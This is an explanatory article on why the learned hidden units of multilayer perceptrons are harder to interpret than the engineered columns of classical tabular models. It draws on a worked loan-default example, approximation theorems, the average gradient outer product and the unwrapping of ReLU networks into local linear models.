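# How a Multilayer Perceptron's Learned Features Differ from Those of Classical Models, and Why They Are Hard to Explain

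## Engineered columns and learned hidden units

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network with one or more layers of simple computing units between its inputs and its prediction, where every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Lenders, hospitals and insurers can train either an MLP or a classical model on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with each column having its own meaning, such as age or income. The classical models are linear and logistic regression, generalized additive models, decision trees and ensembles of trees. A classical model works on columns that people named or built, while an MLP also computes further quantities from those columns as it trains, and nobody names them. Much of the difficulty in explaining an MLP's predictions comes from these unnamed quantities.

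The word "feature" can refer to either a column or a hidden unit, which causes much confusion. *Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter of an AI textbook, uses it for a network's inputs and also for the units inside, which it calls "features that are never directly observed, but are useful for prediction". Separate terms are safer. An input column is a variable as the model receives it. An engineered feature is a column that a person computes from others before training, such as debt divided by income. A hidden unit is one computed number inside the network, and a row's hidden representation is the list of all hidden-unit values that the row produces in a given layer.

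### One row through four models

Suppose a lender records two input columns for each borrower, the monthly repayment $x_1$ and the spare monthly income $x_2$, both in hundreds of dollars. The lender wants to estimate the probability $p$ that a new applicant will default. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the past borrowers fall into four groups of equal size.

| Group | Repayment $x_1$ | Spare income $x_2$ | Share who defaulted |
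|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | about 5% |
| B | 3 | 5 | about 5% |
| C | 5 | 5 | about 5% |
| D | 5 | 3 | 50% |

Only the borrowers in group D owe more each month than they have to spare.

A logistic regression multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

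The total $z$ is the log-odds of default. A value of −3 corresponds to just under 5 percent and a value of 0 to 50 percent. The model cannot fit this table exactly. Whatever the weights, $z_A + z_C = z_B + z_D$, because each side contains each repayment and each income exactly once. So if A and C are at −3 and D is at 0, B must be at −6. That is a default probability of 0.25 percent, which is nearly twenty times too low. An actual fit would spread the error over all four groups, but no choice of weights removes it. The error is caused by an interaction, which means that the effect of one column on the prediction depends on the value of another. Here a higher repayment raises the risk only for people with little money to spare.

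A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$z = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2), \qquad p = \sigma(z)$$

Curves help when a straight line is wrong for a single column. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives two examples. An increase in income from 0 to 50 thousand probably raises the chance of repayment more than an increase from 1 million to 1.05 million, and the risk of death rises as body temperature moves away from 37°C in either direction. With a linear model, an analyst has to handle this by hand, using the logarithm of income or the distance from 37°C as the column. A generalized additive model can fit the curve from the data. But this doesn't help with group B, because the sum of two one-column curves obeys the same equation, $z_A + z_C = z_B + z_D$. The model can avoid that constraint only if someone, or an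 automatic search, adds a two-column term $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$.

A decision tree cuts the space of possible rows into regions $R_1, \dots, R_M$ and predicts one constant $c_m$ in each:

$$p = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m \, \mathbb{1}\{(x_1, x_2) \in R_m\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the row lies in the region and 0 otherwise. Every row falls into exactly one leaf, according to the textbook chapter *Decision trees*, so only one term of the sum can be nonzero. A tree can represent the interaction in the table above with three leaves: 5 percent if $x_1 \le 4$; 5 percent if $x_1 > 4$ and $x_2 > 4$; and 50 percent if $x_1 > 4$ and $x_2 \le 4$. But each cut uses only one column, so an applicant with a repayment of 3.5 and spare income of 1 lands in the first leaf and gets 5 percent, despite having a larger shortfall than anyone in group D. To follow the line $x_1 = x_2$, the tree would need a staircase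 of many small rectangles.

An MLP with one hidden layer of $K$ units works in two steps:

$$h_j = \max(0,\; w_{j1} x_1 + w_{j2} x_2 + b_j) \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, K$$

$$p = \sigma(v_0 + v_1 h_1 + \dots + v_K h_K)$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the columns and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Any further hidden layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it.

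The second line is a logistic regression. Like the first model, it has an intercept and one weight per term, but its terms are hidden units instead of named columns. If the network predicts an amount instead of a probability, the $\sigma$ drops out and the last layer is an ordinary linear regression. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the chapter on MLPs in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, also describes the output layer as a linear model applied to $h$ rather than to $x$. An MLP therefore differs from a regression only in how it produces the hidden units.

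Without the ReLU, each $h_j$ would be a weighted sum of columns and the output would be a weighted sum of those sums, so the network would reduce to a logistic regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$, however many layers it had.

### The shortfall, by hand and by training

An analyst who looks at the loan table will soon see what matters in it, and can write one more column:

$$\text{shortfall} = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

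The shortfall column equals 2 for group D and 0 for everyone else. A logistic regression on this single column, with $z = -3 + 1.5 \times \text{shortfall}$, gives A, B and C a probability of 4.7 percent and D a probability of 50 percent. The model is as simple as before because the analyst has built the interaction into the column instead of the model.

Suppose an MLP has one hidden unit, with $w_{11} = 1$, $w_{12} = -1$, $b_1 = 0$, $v_0 = -3$ and $v_1 = 1.5$. For a row from group D, the weighted sum is $5 - 3 = 2$, the ReLU leaves it at 2, and the last layer gives $-3 + 1.5 \times 2 = 0$, which corresponds to a prediction of 50 percent. For a row from group B, the weighted sum is −2, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the prediction is again 4.7 percent. The hidden unit equals the shortfall column on every possible row, so the two models always give the same prediction.

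People chose the weights in that example, however. In practice training finds them, starting from small random values. For each row, the procedure compares the predicted $p$ with the outcome $y$ (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) and works out how the error would change with each weight. With the usual loss function for probabilities, the derivative for the hidden unit's first weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{11}} = (p - y)\, v_1 \, x_1$$

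if the unit's weighted sum is positive, and zero if it is not. Training then moves $w_{11}$ a little in the direction that lowers the error, does the same for all the other weights, and repeats. Nothing in the formula refers to being short of money. The outcome $y$ enters only through the error at the output, and the training data contain no target value for $h_1$ at all, which, as *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains, is why such layers have the name "hidden". If a unit close to the shortfall turns up, it does so because it happened to reduce the error. The same chapter works through a small network with neat whole-number weights and then warns that gradient descent would usually not find a solution so clean, and that where it ends up depends on the initial values.

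*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), which presented the training method, also described the choice between writing a column and fitting a unit. Its example was the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A network without hidden units cannot compute this from the two inputs alone, but it can if someone supplies a third input that equals 1 only when both of the others do. Alternatively, the network can have one hidden unit that adds the two inputs and switches on above 1.5, which happens only when both are 1. The hidden unit's value then enters the output unit's sum as one more input. The output unit adds the two original inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's value, and switches on above 0.5. With one input on, the sum is 1 and the output is on; with both on, the sum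 is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ and the output is off.

XOR mattered because of the perceptron, an early network with no trainable hidden units. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such networks cannot solve a large number of interesting problems. Many readers took this as the end of neural networks, although, as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* points out, the book demonstrated much less than that. Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units would remove the limit, but nobody had a rule for training them that was as dependable as the perceptron's. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, published in *Nature*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented a procedure for training hidden units and wrote that its ability to create useful new features distinguished it from the perceptron's procedure.

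### Where the two kinds of feature part ways

The shortfall column had a name and a definition before the model existed, so a loan officer can object that "spare income" ought to leave out overtime. A hidden unit has an index and some weights, and a person has to propose any meaning afterwards. In the 1986 paper, for example, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The input had a separate unit for each person, so it contained nothing about nationality or age. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network got the remaining four right, and the researchers examined the weights of the six hidden units that encoded people. One unit mostly separated English from Italian, another tracked the generation and another the branch of the family. They had interpreted three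 of the six units, even though they knew the structure of the data completely and had shrunk every weight slightly at each step to make the weights easier to interpret.

A hidden unit also differs from an engineered column in that it changes during training. When a regression trains on the shortfall, its weight on that column changes, but the column stays as the analyst wrote it. In the MLP, the hidden unit and the weight on it change together. The derivative above contains $v_1$, the last layer's weight, so how the hidden unit changes depends on how the predictor currently uses it, and the change in $v_1$ depends in turn on what the hidden unit currently computes. Rumelhart and colleagues made the same distinction. They did not count the "feature analysers" between a perceptron's input and output as true hidden units, because people had fixed the incoming connections by hand. Training a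 logistic regression is a convex problem, so in theory it converges to the same minimum from any starting point. Because an MLP fits its layers jointly, its training has no such guarantee, and two runs on the same table can end with different hidden units.

Engineered columns and hidden units also differ in how many inputs they use. The shortfall uses two columns, and would still use two if the lender's table had twenty. In a fully connected layer, every hidden unit receives every input. With twenty columns and a hundred units in the first layer, each unit has twenty weights and the layer has two thousand. Some of the weights will be small, but ordinary training generally doesn't make them exactly zero, and a weighted sum of age, income, postcode indicators and many other columns rarely has a name.

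The last difference is the one that does most damage to a unit-by-unit reading. An engineered feature usually carries one idea. A network can spread one idea over several units, because the last layer only needs their weighted sum to come out right. *Neural Network and Deep Learning (Introduction)*, a set of lecture notes from a UCLA econometrics course, has a neat case with two columns and two hidden units that square their weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU:

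$$h_1 = (x_1 + x_2)^2, \quad h_2 = (x_1 - x_2)^2, \quad \tfrac{1}{4}h_1 - \tfrac{1}{4}h_2 = x_1 x_2$$

The network computes the product of the columns, a plain interaction, but neither unit computes it alone. The shortfall can also be split across units. For positive amounts, it equals $x_1 - x_2 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, a weighted sum of three possible ReLU units, none of which computes the shortfall alone.

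Trained networks do this as well. In another task from the 1986 paper, a network with two hidden units learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Both units read all six inputs, with the same weights but opposite signs. A symmetrical pattern leaves both units off, and any other pattern turns on one of them, which then suppresses the output. The pair together represents asymmetry, because each unit alone is also off for about half of the asymmetrical patterns.

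Decision trees do not fit this contrast neatly. Training also builds a tree's leaves, and it chooses cuts such as $x_1 > 4$. But a leaf's definition is a short list of conditions on named columns, so a person can read what the leaf represents. In an ensemble of several hundred trees, each leaf is still readable in this way but the summed output is not, which is one reason a classical model is not always readable.

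### Explanations by design and after the fact

An intrinsic explanation is one that a person reads directly from the parts a model uses to predict. A separate method produces a post hoc explanation of the model's behaviour after training. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) ties each approach to a belief about performance. Those who build intrinsic explanations constrain the architecture to produce them, and believe that the constrained model can predict as well as a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. Those who work post hoc train the model without regard for explanation, and expect unconstrained models to be more widely applicable. Accuracy on real tabular data is relevant to that dispute, but it is a separate matter from what an explanation contains.

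The analyst's regression on the loan table has a one-line intrinsic explanation: each additional hundred dollars of shortfall multiplies the odds of default by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. For an MLP, a common post hoc approach is to change an input and observe how the output changes. If the repayment rises from 3 to 5, the predicted risk stays at 5 percent for people with spare income of 5 but rises from 5 to 50 percent for people with spare income of 3. A partial dependence plot, which gives the average prediction at each value of one column, would show a rise of about 23 percentage points. That average is correct, but nobody in the table has a predicted risk that rises by that amount.

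Researchers agree less on these terms than the two definitions suggest. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, devote an appendix to the definitions that other researchers have published. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) acknowledges that there is no consensus on what interpretability means and relies instead on usage among actuaries, who widely accept linear models, standard decision trees and generalized additive models as interpretable. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book on interpretable machine learning, would apply "entirely interpretable" only to very sparse regressions and very short trees, if to anything. A person can still read the coefficients of a regression with hundreds of columns one at a time, but that is a weaker property than being entirely interpretable.

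Molnar also shows that the two categories overlap. The logistic regression on the raw columns has $z = -3 + 1.5x_1 - 1.5x_2$, and both columns average 4 over the four groups. Each column's contribution to a borrower's log-odds is its distance from its average multiplied by its weight. For a borrower in group D, the repayment contributes $1.5 \times (5 - 4) = 1.5$ and the spare income contributes $-1.5 \times (3 - 4) = 1.5$. This looks like reading off the coefficients, but it is also a calculation of Shapley values, which average a column's effect over all orders in which columns can be revealed to the model. Most people classify Shapley values as a post hoc method.

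An MLP is not necessarily opaque. Anyone who knows the two columns can look at the one-unit MLP's weights, 1 and −1, recognize the shortfall, and explain the network as fully as the regression. A method that uses only inputs and outputs, which Molnar calls model-agnostic, has to give the MLP and the regression identical explanations, because their predictions agree on every row. It would give the same explanation for a network that spread the shortfall over three or thirty units.

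## Why learned features can do more than a fixed list

An analyst who has spotted the shortfall doesn't need a hidden layer for the loan table. The problem is harder when nobody knows which column to add. The analyst could then add every product, ratio and threshold that seems plausible, and fit a regression to weight them. Whether a long enough list makes hidden units unnecessary is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends heavily on the number of input columns.

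### Adjustable units against a list written in advance

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared the two approaches on one class of smooth functions. Each function in the class is a mixture of waves, and a number $C$ limits how much it can wiggle, by capping the total strength of the waves when each counts in proportion to its frequency. Barron's networks had one hidden layer of $n$ sigmoidal units, which climb from 0 to 1 where a ReLU would keep rising. For every function in the class, some setting of the weights keeps the mean squared error below the first bound here. The second bound applies to any $n$ features that a person fixes before seeing the function. However well that person chooses, the class contains a function on which even the best regression on the list has at least this much error:

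$$\text{adjustable units: error} \le \frac{(2rC)^2}{n}, \qquad \text{fixed list: worst-case error} \ge \frac{\kappa^2 C^2}{d^2}\; n^{-2/d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input columns, $r$ is the radius of the region that the inputs come from, and $\kappa$ is a constant. With $d = 20$, the second bound shrinks only as $n^{-0.1}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 features improves the first bound 100-fold and the second about 1.6-fold. To improve the second bound 100-fold, the list would have to grow by a factor of $10^{20}$. (The constants in front differ, so the bounds compare how fast the error falls, not how large it is at a given $n$.)

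A fixed list of features falls short because there are too many possible waves for it to cover. With many columns, there are exponentially many waves of the same frequency, all pointing in different directions and uncorrelated with one another. For any $2n$ of these waves, each of size 1, a list of $n$ features can capture at most half of the squared size on average, so it must miss at least half of the squared size of some wave. An adjustable unit avoids this problem because its weights set its direction and can be changed to point towards whichever wave the function contains.

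Barron's lower bound covers models whose features don't depend on the target, such as a regression on preset columns or a generalized additive model that builds its curves from preset pieces. It doesn't cover decision trees, which choose their cuts after seeing the data, or MLPs. It also doesn't cover a regression if an analyst studied the defaults before writing the shortfall column.

The constant $C$ can grow exponentially with the number of columns, which makes the first bound useless in practice, although Barron lists many functions for which $C$ grows only like $d$ or $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem also shows only that good weights exist, not that training finds them, and Barron knew of no algorithm proven to find them in a reasonable time.

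### What training has to contribute

Suppose the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. The network is then another regression on a fixed list of features, except that the features are random instead of chosen by an analyst. Theorists studied a similar case around 2018 and 2019, when they published several proofs that very wide networks train successfully. In those proofs, the hidden weights hardly move from their starting values.

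*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) shows that such a network can struggle to approximate even a single ReLU unit. The unit reads $d$ normally distributed columns and has a weight vector of Euclidean length $d^2$. To get the mean squared error down to 1/50, the number of random features multiplied by the largest last-layer weight must grow exponentially with $d$, though this growth is harmless with only two columns. The result is more specific than Barron's because it identifies a hard function, whereas Barron's shows only that a large class contains one. A single ReLU unit is about the simplest thing an MLP can contain, and gradient-based training can learn it.

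*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that how much a network's hidden weights move during training depends on seemingly minor choices. It reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU units, given two input columns, learns to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and gathered around the three directions of the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the hidden weights barely moved. Theorists call the first regime "rich" and the second "lazy". Anyone who tried to interpret the lazy network's hidden units would mostly be interpreting their random starting values.

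For the rich case, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can find features that no fixed list of reasonable size can match. In their setting each input is a sum of patterns from an unknown dictionary. Only $k$ of the patterns matter, and the label depends on how many of those $k$ are present, for example on whether the number is odd. A network of polynomial size, trained by gradient descent, reaches any error level they ask for. For a regression on $N$ fixed features with coefficients of total size at most $B$, some version of the problem leaves a loss of at least

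$$p_0\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{2N}\,B}{2^k}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that an irrelevant pattern is present. Each additional relevant pattern doubles the $\sqrt{2N}\,B$ that the fixed list needs to keep up.

The proof also shows how training produces the features. In the first step, a hidden unit's weights move roughly in the direction of the average of label times input. Relevant patterns correlate with the label, so they remain in this average, while each irrelevant pattern nearly cancels out. But there are many irrelevant patterns, and together what is left of them can outweigh the relevant ones. The second step shrinks the irrelevant part relative to the relevant part, and the remaining steps fit the last layer. In a simulation with 100 patterns, five of them relevant, there were about 75 million possible sets of five. A classifier trained on the hidden units after one step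 was correct about 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. One trained on them after two steps was correct about 100 percent of the time.

This depends on each relevant pattern being correlated with the label on its own. When Shi and colleagues removed those correlations by making all the patterns independent coin flips, neither the network nor the fixed-feature methods did better than chance. They also proved that a broad class of algorithms, including the usual form of gradient descent, must fail in that case. So an MLP cannot discover every kind of interaction. The proof that the network succeeds when the correlations are present uses carefully chosen step sizes and some added noise, and it assumes patterns tidier than the columns of a real table.

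### The average gradient outer product

These theorems show that useful features can emerge, but give no way of seeing which ones a particular network has found. One candidate is a matrix called the average gradient outer product. For a model $f$ and a row $x$, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is a list of slopes, one per column, each giving how fast the output rises when that column rises slightly and the others stay put. Multiplying every slope by every slope gives a $d \times d$ table, the outer product. Averaging over the $N$ rows gives the matrix:

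$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

Each diagonal entry is one column's average squared slope, which *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) describes as that column's "importance". An off-diagonal entry is positive if its two columns tend to push the output in the same direction, and negative if they tend to push it in opposite directions.

For the one-unit network that computes the shortfall, take the log-odds $-3 + 1.5\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ as the output. In group D, the only group with a shortfall, the slopes are $1.5$ and $-1.5$. In group B they are both zero. Groups A and C sit exactly on the kink of the ReLU, where the slope is undefined, and software usually takes it as zero. Averaging over the four groups gives

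$$A = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & -2.25 \\ -2.25 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.56 & -0.56 \\ -0.56 & 0.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal of $A$ shows that both columns matter equally, and the full matrix also shows how they act in combination. The average squared slope in a direction $v$ is $v^\top A v$, which is zero for $v = (1, 1)$ and large for $v = (1, -1)$. So raising repayment and income by the same amount doesn't change the prediction, but moving them in opposite directions does. The prediction is most sensitive along the top eigenvector of $A$, which here corresponds to the mixture $x_1 - x_2$.

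Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, claim that training writes this matrix into the weights. If $W$ holds a layer's weights, with one row per hidden unit, then $W^\top W$ adds up, over all units, the products of the weights they give to each pair of inputs. The claim, which they call the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess that serves as a starting point), is that in every layer of a trained network

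$$W^\top W \propto A$$

with $A$ computed from the slopes of the output with respect to that layer's inputs. Later versions allow a power of $A$. In the shortfall network $W = (1, -1)$, so $W^\top W$ has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, which is exactly proportional to $A$.

The ansatz always holds with one hidden unit, because every gradient is a multiple of that unit's weights, but it can fail with more. For example, the three-unit version of the shortfall is built from $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, so $W^\top W$ has 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it. This matrix gives a positive value in the direction $(1, 1)$, but the prediction never changes in that direction, so every positive power of $A$ gives zero there. The ansatz is therefore a claim about the weights that training tends to produce, and it needs evidence.

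### Evidence from tables

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 121 tabular classification tasks. They initialized the first layer's weights close to zero and subtracted these initial weights before computing $W^\top W$. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85, which is high, but individual networks could still depart from the rule.

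They then used the matrix to give learned features to a model that normally has none. A kernel machine predicts for a new row by comparing it with the training rows, using a fixed measure of similarity. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel machine and computes its average gradient outer product. It uses that matrix to stretch the input space in the directions that most affect the predictions and shrink it in the others, then fits again. It has no hidden units and needs no backpropagation.

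Because everything else stays the same, the comparison isolates the effect of learning the features. On the 121 tables, average accuracy rose from 83.76 percent with the fixed kernel to 85.37 percent with the learned one. The gain is real but modest compared with the exponential gaps in the theorems. Fixed features evidently do better on typical tables than in the worst case. The method also does not always match the networks it imitates. Pasternak found that it did much worse than they did on arithmetic problems with mislabelled, unbalanced or awkwardly encoded data.

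*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version adapted to tabular data. It can use only the diagonal of the matrix, which reweights the columns without mixing them. It also splits large tables like a decision tree, but cuts at the median along the top eigenvector instead of along a single column, then fits a separate recursive feature machine in each leaf. On the TALENT benchmark, it ranked first across 100 regression tables and third across 200 classification tables.

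Splitting also matters for explanation. In a synthetic example, the output depended on columns 1, 3 and 5 when column 0 was positive, and on columns 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. A single recursive feature machine would mark all seven columns as relevant. xRFM split on column 0 and then found the right three columns on each side. But it typically stops splitting once a leaf has at most 60,000 rows, so most ordinary tables would get a single leaf and one matrix for all their rows.

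### Proofs and counterexamples

The original proofs of the ansatz covered narrow cases, such as training on a single example or keeping all the later layers random. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved it in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* for networks of any depth with no non-linear functions. If the $L$ layers start out suitably balanced and training takes infinitely small steps, $W_1^\top W_1 = A^{1/L}$ holds exactly throughout training. Without the balanced start, it holds in the limit if training includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

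Such a network is only a linear regression in disguise, and a single layer of ReLUs is enough to break the rule. Tansley and colleagues take the function $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$, with the four sign combinations equally likely. A network with two hidden units and no intercepts can represent it in essentially one way, with one unit per column, so $W^\top W$ has zeros off the diagonal. But both slopes equal 1 whenever both columns are positive, which is a quarter of the time, and so

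$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

No positive power of $A$ removes the off-diagonal entries. Adding a third unit whose input is $x_1 + x_2$ and whose output weight is zero makes the two matrices match perfectly, even though that unit doesn't affect the network's output.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with an equation that must hold. When training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ has converged, the loss no longer changes with the weights, so $\lambda W + \partial L/\partial W = 0$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ and rearranging gives

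$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for row $i$ and $\nabla_h \ell_i$ is the slope of that row's loss with respect to it. The price of exactness is that the formula needs the true outcomes as well as the model, and that it says little about the weights before training has converged.

They also construct a case where the ansatz fails badly. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and nearly every row is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. On that row the slopes for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are zero, so the average gradient outer product almost entirely reflects the first two columns. The network's weights are mostly on the other two, because it must fit the rare rows and $x_3x_4$ has a coefficient fifty times larger. In a trained network with ten hidden units, the cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ (where 1 means proportional) was below 0.068 for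 the average gradient outer product and 0.994 for the exact formula. The data are contrived, but a lender's table may well contain a rare type of borrower for whom two columns that usually have no effect are decisive.

Simon and colleagues sum up the ansatz in 2026 as "heuristic and inexact", often strikingly accurate about the top eigenvectors, and only partly explained.

### What the matrix leaves out

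Computing $A$ for a trained network doesn't require the ansatz, and $A$ can be informative as a post hoc explanation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and the diagonal of the matrix highlighted the eyes. To check this, they altered the test photographs, on which the network's accuracy had been 90.79 percent. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points.

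For a network of the form $f(x) = g(Bx)$, where $B$ holds the mixtures, the matrix $A$ shows which mixtures matter but not the shape of $g$, the function the network applies to them. Three models of the loan table illustrate this: a regression on the raw columns, the shortfall network, and the same network with its hidden weights reversed, so that it assigns higher risk to people with money to spare.

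| Log-odds of default | Predicted risk, group B | Predicted risk, group D | $A$, as a multiple of $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3 + 1.5x_1 - 1.5x_2$ | 0.25% | 50% | 2.25 |
| $-3 + 1.5\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ | 4.7% | 50% | 0.56 |
| $-3 + 1.5\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ | 50% | 4.7% | 0.56 |

The shortfall network and its reversal have the same matrix, because the products of the slopes don't change when every slope changes sign. A loan officer who saw only $A$ could not tell whether the network penalizes people who are short of money or people who are not.

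A column can also have a large slope but little effect on the output. With one choice of its parameter, an example from Tansley and colleagues amounts to the function $x_2 + 0.1\cos(100x_1)$. The column $x_1$ adds a fast ripple that changes the output by at most 0.2. Yet when $x_1$ is spread evenly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, its diagonal entry in the matrix is 50, compared with 1 for $x_2$. In a decision tree, a column can have a large effect but zero slope, because the predictions are flat except at the cuts. The matrix is therefore zero for every tree, whatever columns it uses.

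When a single mixture accounts for nearly all of $A$, a person can recover the missing function by plotting the output against that mixture. For the shortfall network, plotting the log-odds against $x_1 - x_2$ gives a flat line that turns upwards at zero, and this plot fully explains the network. This stops working with more mixtures. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 20-column data whose target depended on five mixtures. The first-layer weights revealed a five-dimensional structure, more clearly with 8,192 rows than with 2,048. Five dimensions are far fewer than 20, but still too many to plot the function.

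## Exact descriptions of a trained network and what they cost

The average gradient outer product summarizes a network in one matrix, from which the network's function can't be recovered. A ReLU network can also be described exactly, as a set of linear models, each applying to one region of the input space. A short calculation finds the linear model for any given row of the table, but a trained network can need almost as many linear models as the table has rows.

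### On/off patterns

The hidden unit in the shortfall network is on when the repayment exceeds the spare income and off otherwise, so the network amounts to two formulas for the log-odds of default:

$$z = \begin{cases} -3 + 1.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 & \text{if } x_1 > x_2 \\ -3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The line $x_1 = x_2$ splits the possible borrowers into two regions. The network is the same as the logistic regression on the raw columns in one region and constant in the other.

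Larger networks work the same way. For a given row, write down a 1 for every hidden unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This list is the row's activation pattern, and all the possible rows that share a pattern make up an activation region. Within a region, every ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so it does the same as multiplying by 1 or 0. For two hidden layers with weights $W_1, W_2$ and intercepts $b_1, b_2$, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with the pattern's ones and zeros on the diagonal. Then

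$$z = v^\top D_2\big(W_2 D_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + v_0$$

and multiplying out gives

$$z = \underbrace{\left(v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\right)}_{\text{one coefficient per column}} x \;+\; \underbrace{v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + v^\top D_2 b_2 + v_0}_{\text{intercept}}$$

This is the region's local linear model. Its coefficients are the product of the weight matrices after the inactive units are set to zero. These coefficients are also the slopes used to compute the average gradient outer product.

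Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, built a toolkit around this calculation, which they call unwrapping. Its advantage over reading units one by one is that it doesn't depend on how the network spreads an idea over its units. For example, the three-unit version of the shortfall unwraps into the same two formulas as the one-unit version.

Their toy example shows how a second layer multiplies the regions. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, two units in the first layer and four in the second. The first-layer units compute

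$$z_1 = \frac{-x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

and their boundaries cut the square along its diagonals into four triangles. One of the second-layer units then adds $z_1$ and a quarter of $z_2$, counting each only if it is positive, and subtracts 0.3. Its weights never change, but its formula in terms of the original columns depends on the triangle:

| Triangle | First-layer pattern | Input to this second-layer unit | Regions in the triangle |
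|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | $-0.53x_1 + 0.88x_2 - 0.3$ | 11 |
| Left | 1, 0 | $-0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2 - 0.3$ | 5 |
| Right | 0, 1 | $0.18x_1 + 0.18x_2 - 0.3$ | 5 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | $-0.3$ | 1 |

In the top triangle, the boundary lines of the four second-layer units all cross one another and divide the triangle into 11 pieces. In the left triangle, only $z_1$ is on, so the four lines are parallel and divide it into five strips. The units switch on as $z_1$ passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, always in that order, so some patterns never occur. Of the 64 conceivable patterns for six units, 22 occur in this network.

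### 7,423 formulas for about 7,900 borrowers

*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) restates a 2014 result by Montúfar and colleagues that the number of regions a network can produce grows polynomially with its width and exponentially with its depth. A network with four layers of 40 units has $2^{160}$ conceivable patterns, or about $10^{48}$. These are too many to list, so Sudjianto and colleagues unwrap only the regions that contain at least one training row.

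They did this for a network of that size, trained on credit data that the scoring company FICO released for a 2018 explainability challenge. The table had 9,871 rows and 35 columns, and they used 80 percent of the rows for training. The network unwrapped into 7,423 local linear models, slightly fewer than the roughly 7,900 training rows. Of the regions where these models apply, 98.2 percent contained either a single row or only one of the two outcomes, which leaves about 130 regions with both.

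Each of those formulas exactly describes what the network computes for its borrower. But a formula that covers one borrower reveals little about the next, and if a region doesn't contain both outcomes, its own rows can't be used to check whether the slopes make sense. The list is also much longer than the network. Each formula has 35 coefficients and an intercept, so 7,423 of them contain about 267,000 numbers, while the network has 6,401 weights and intercepts.

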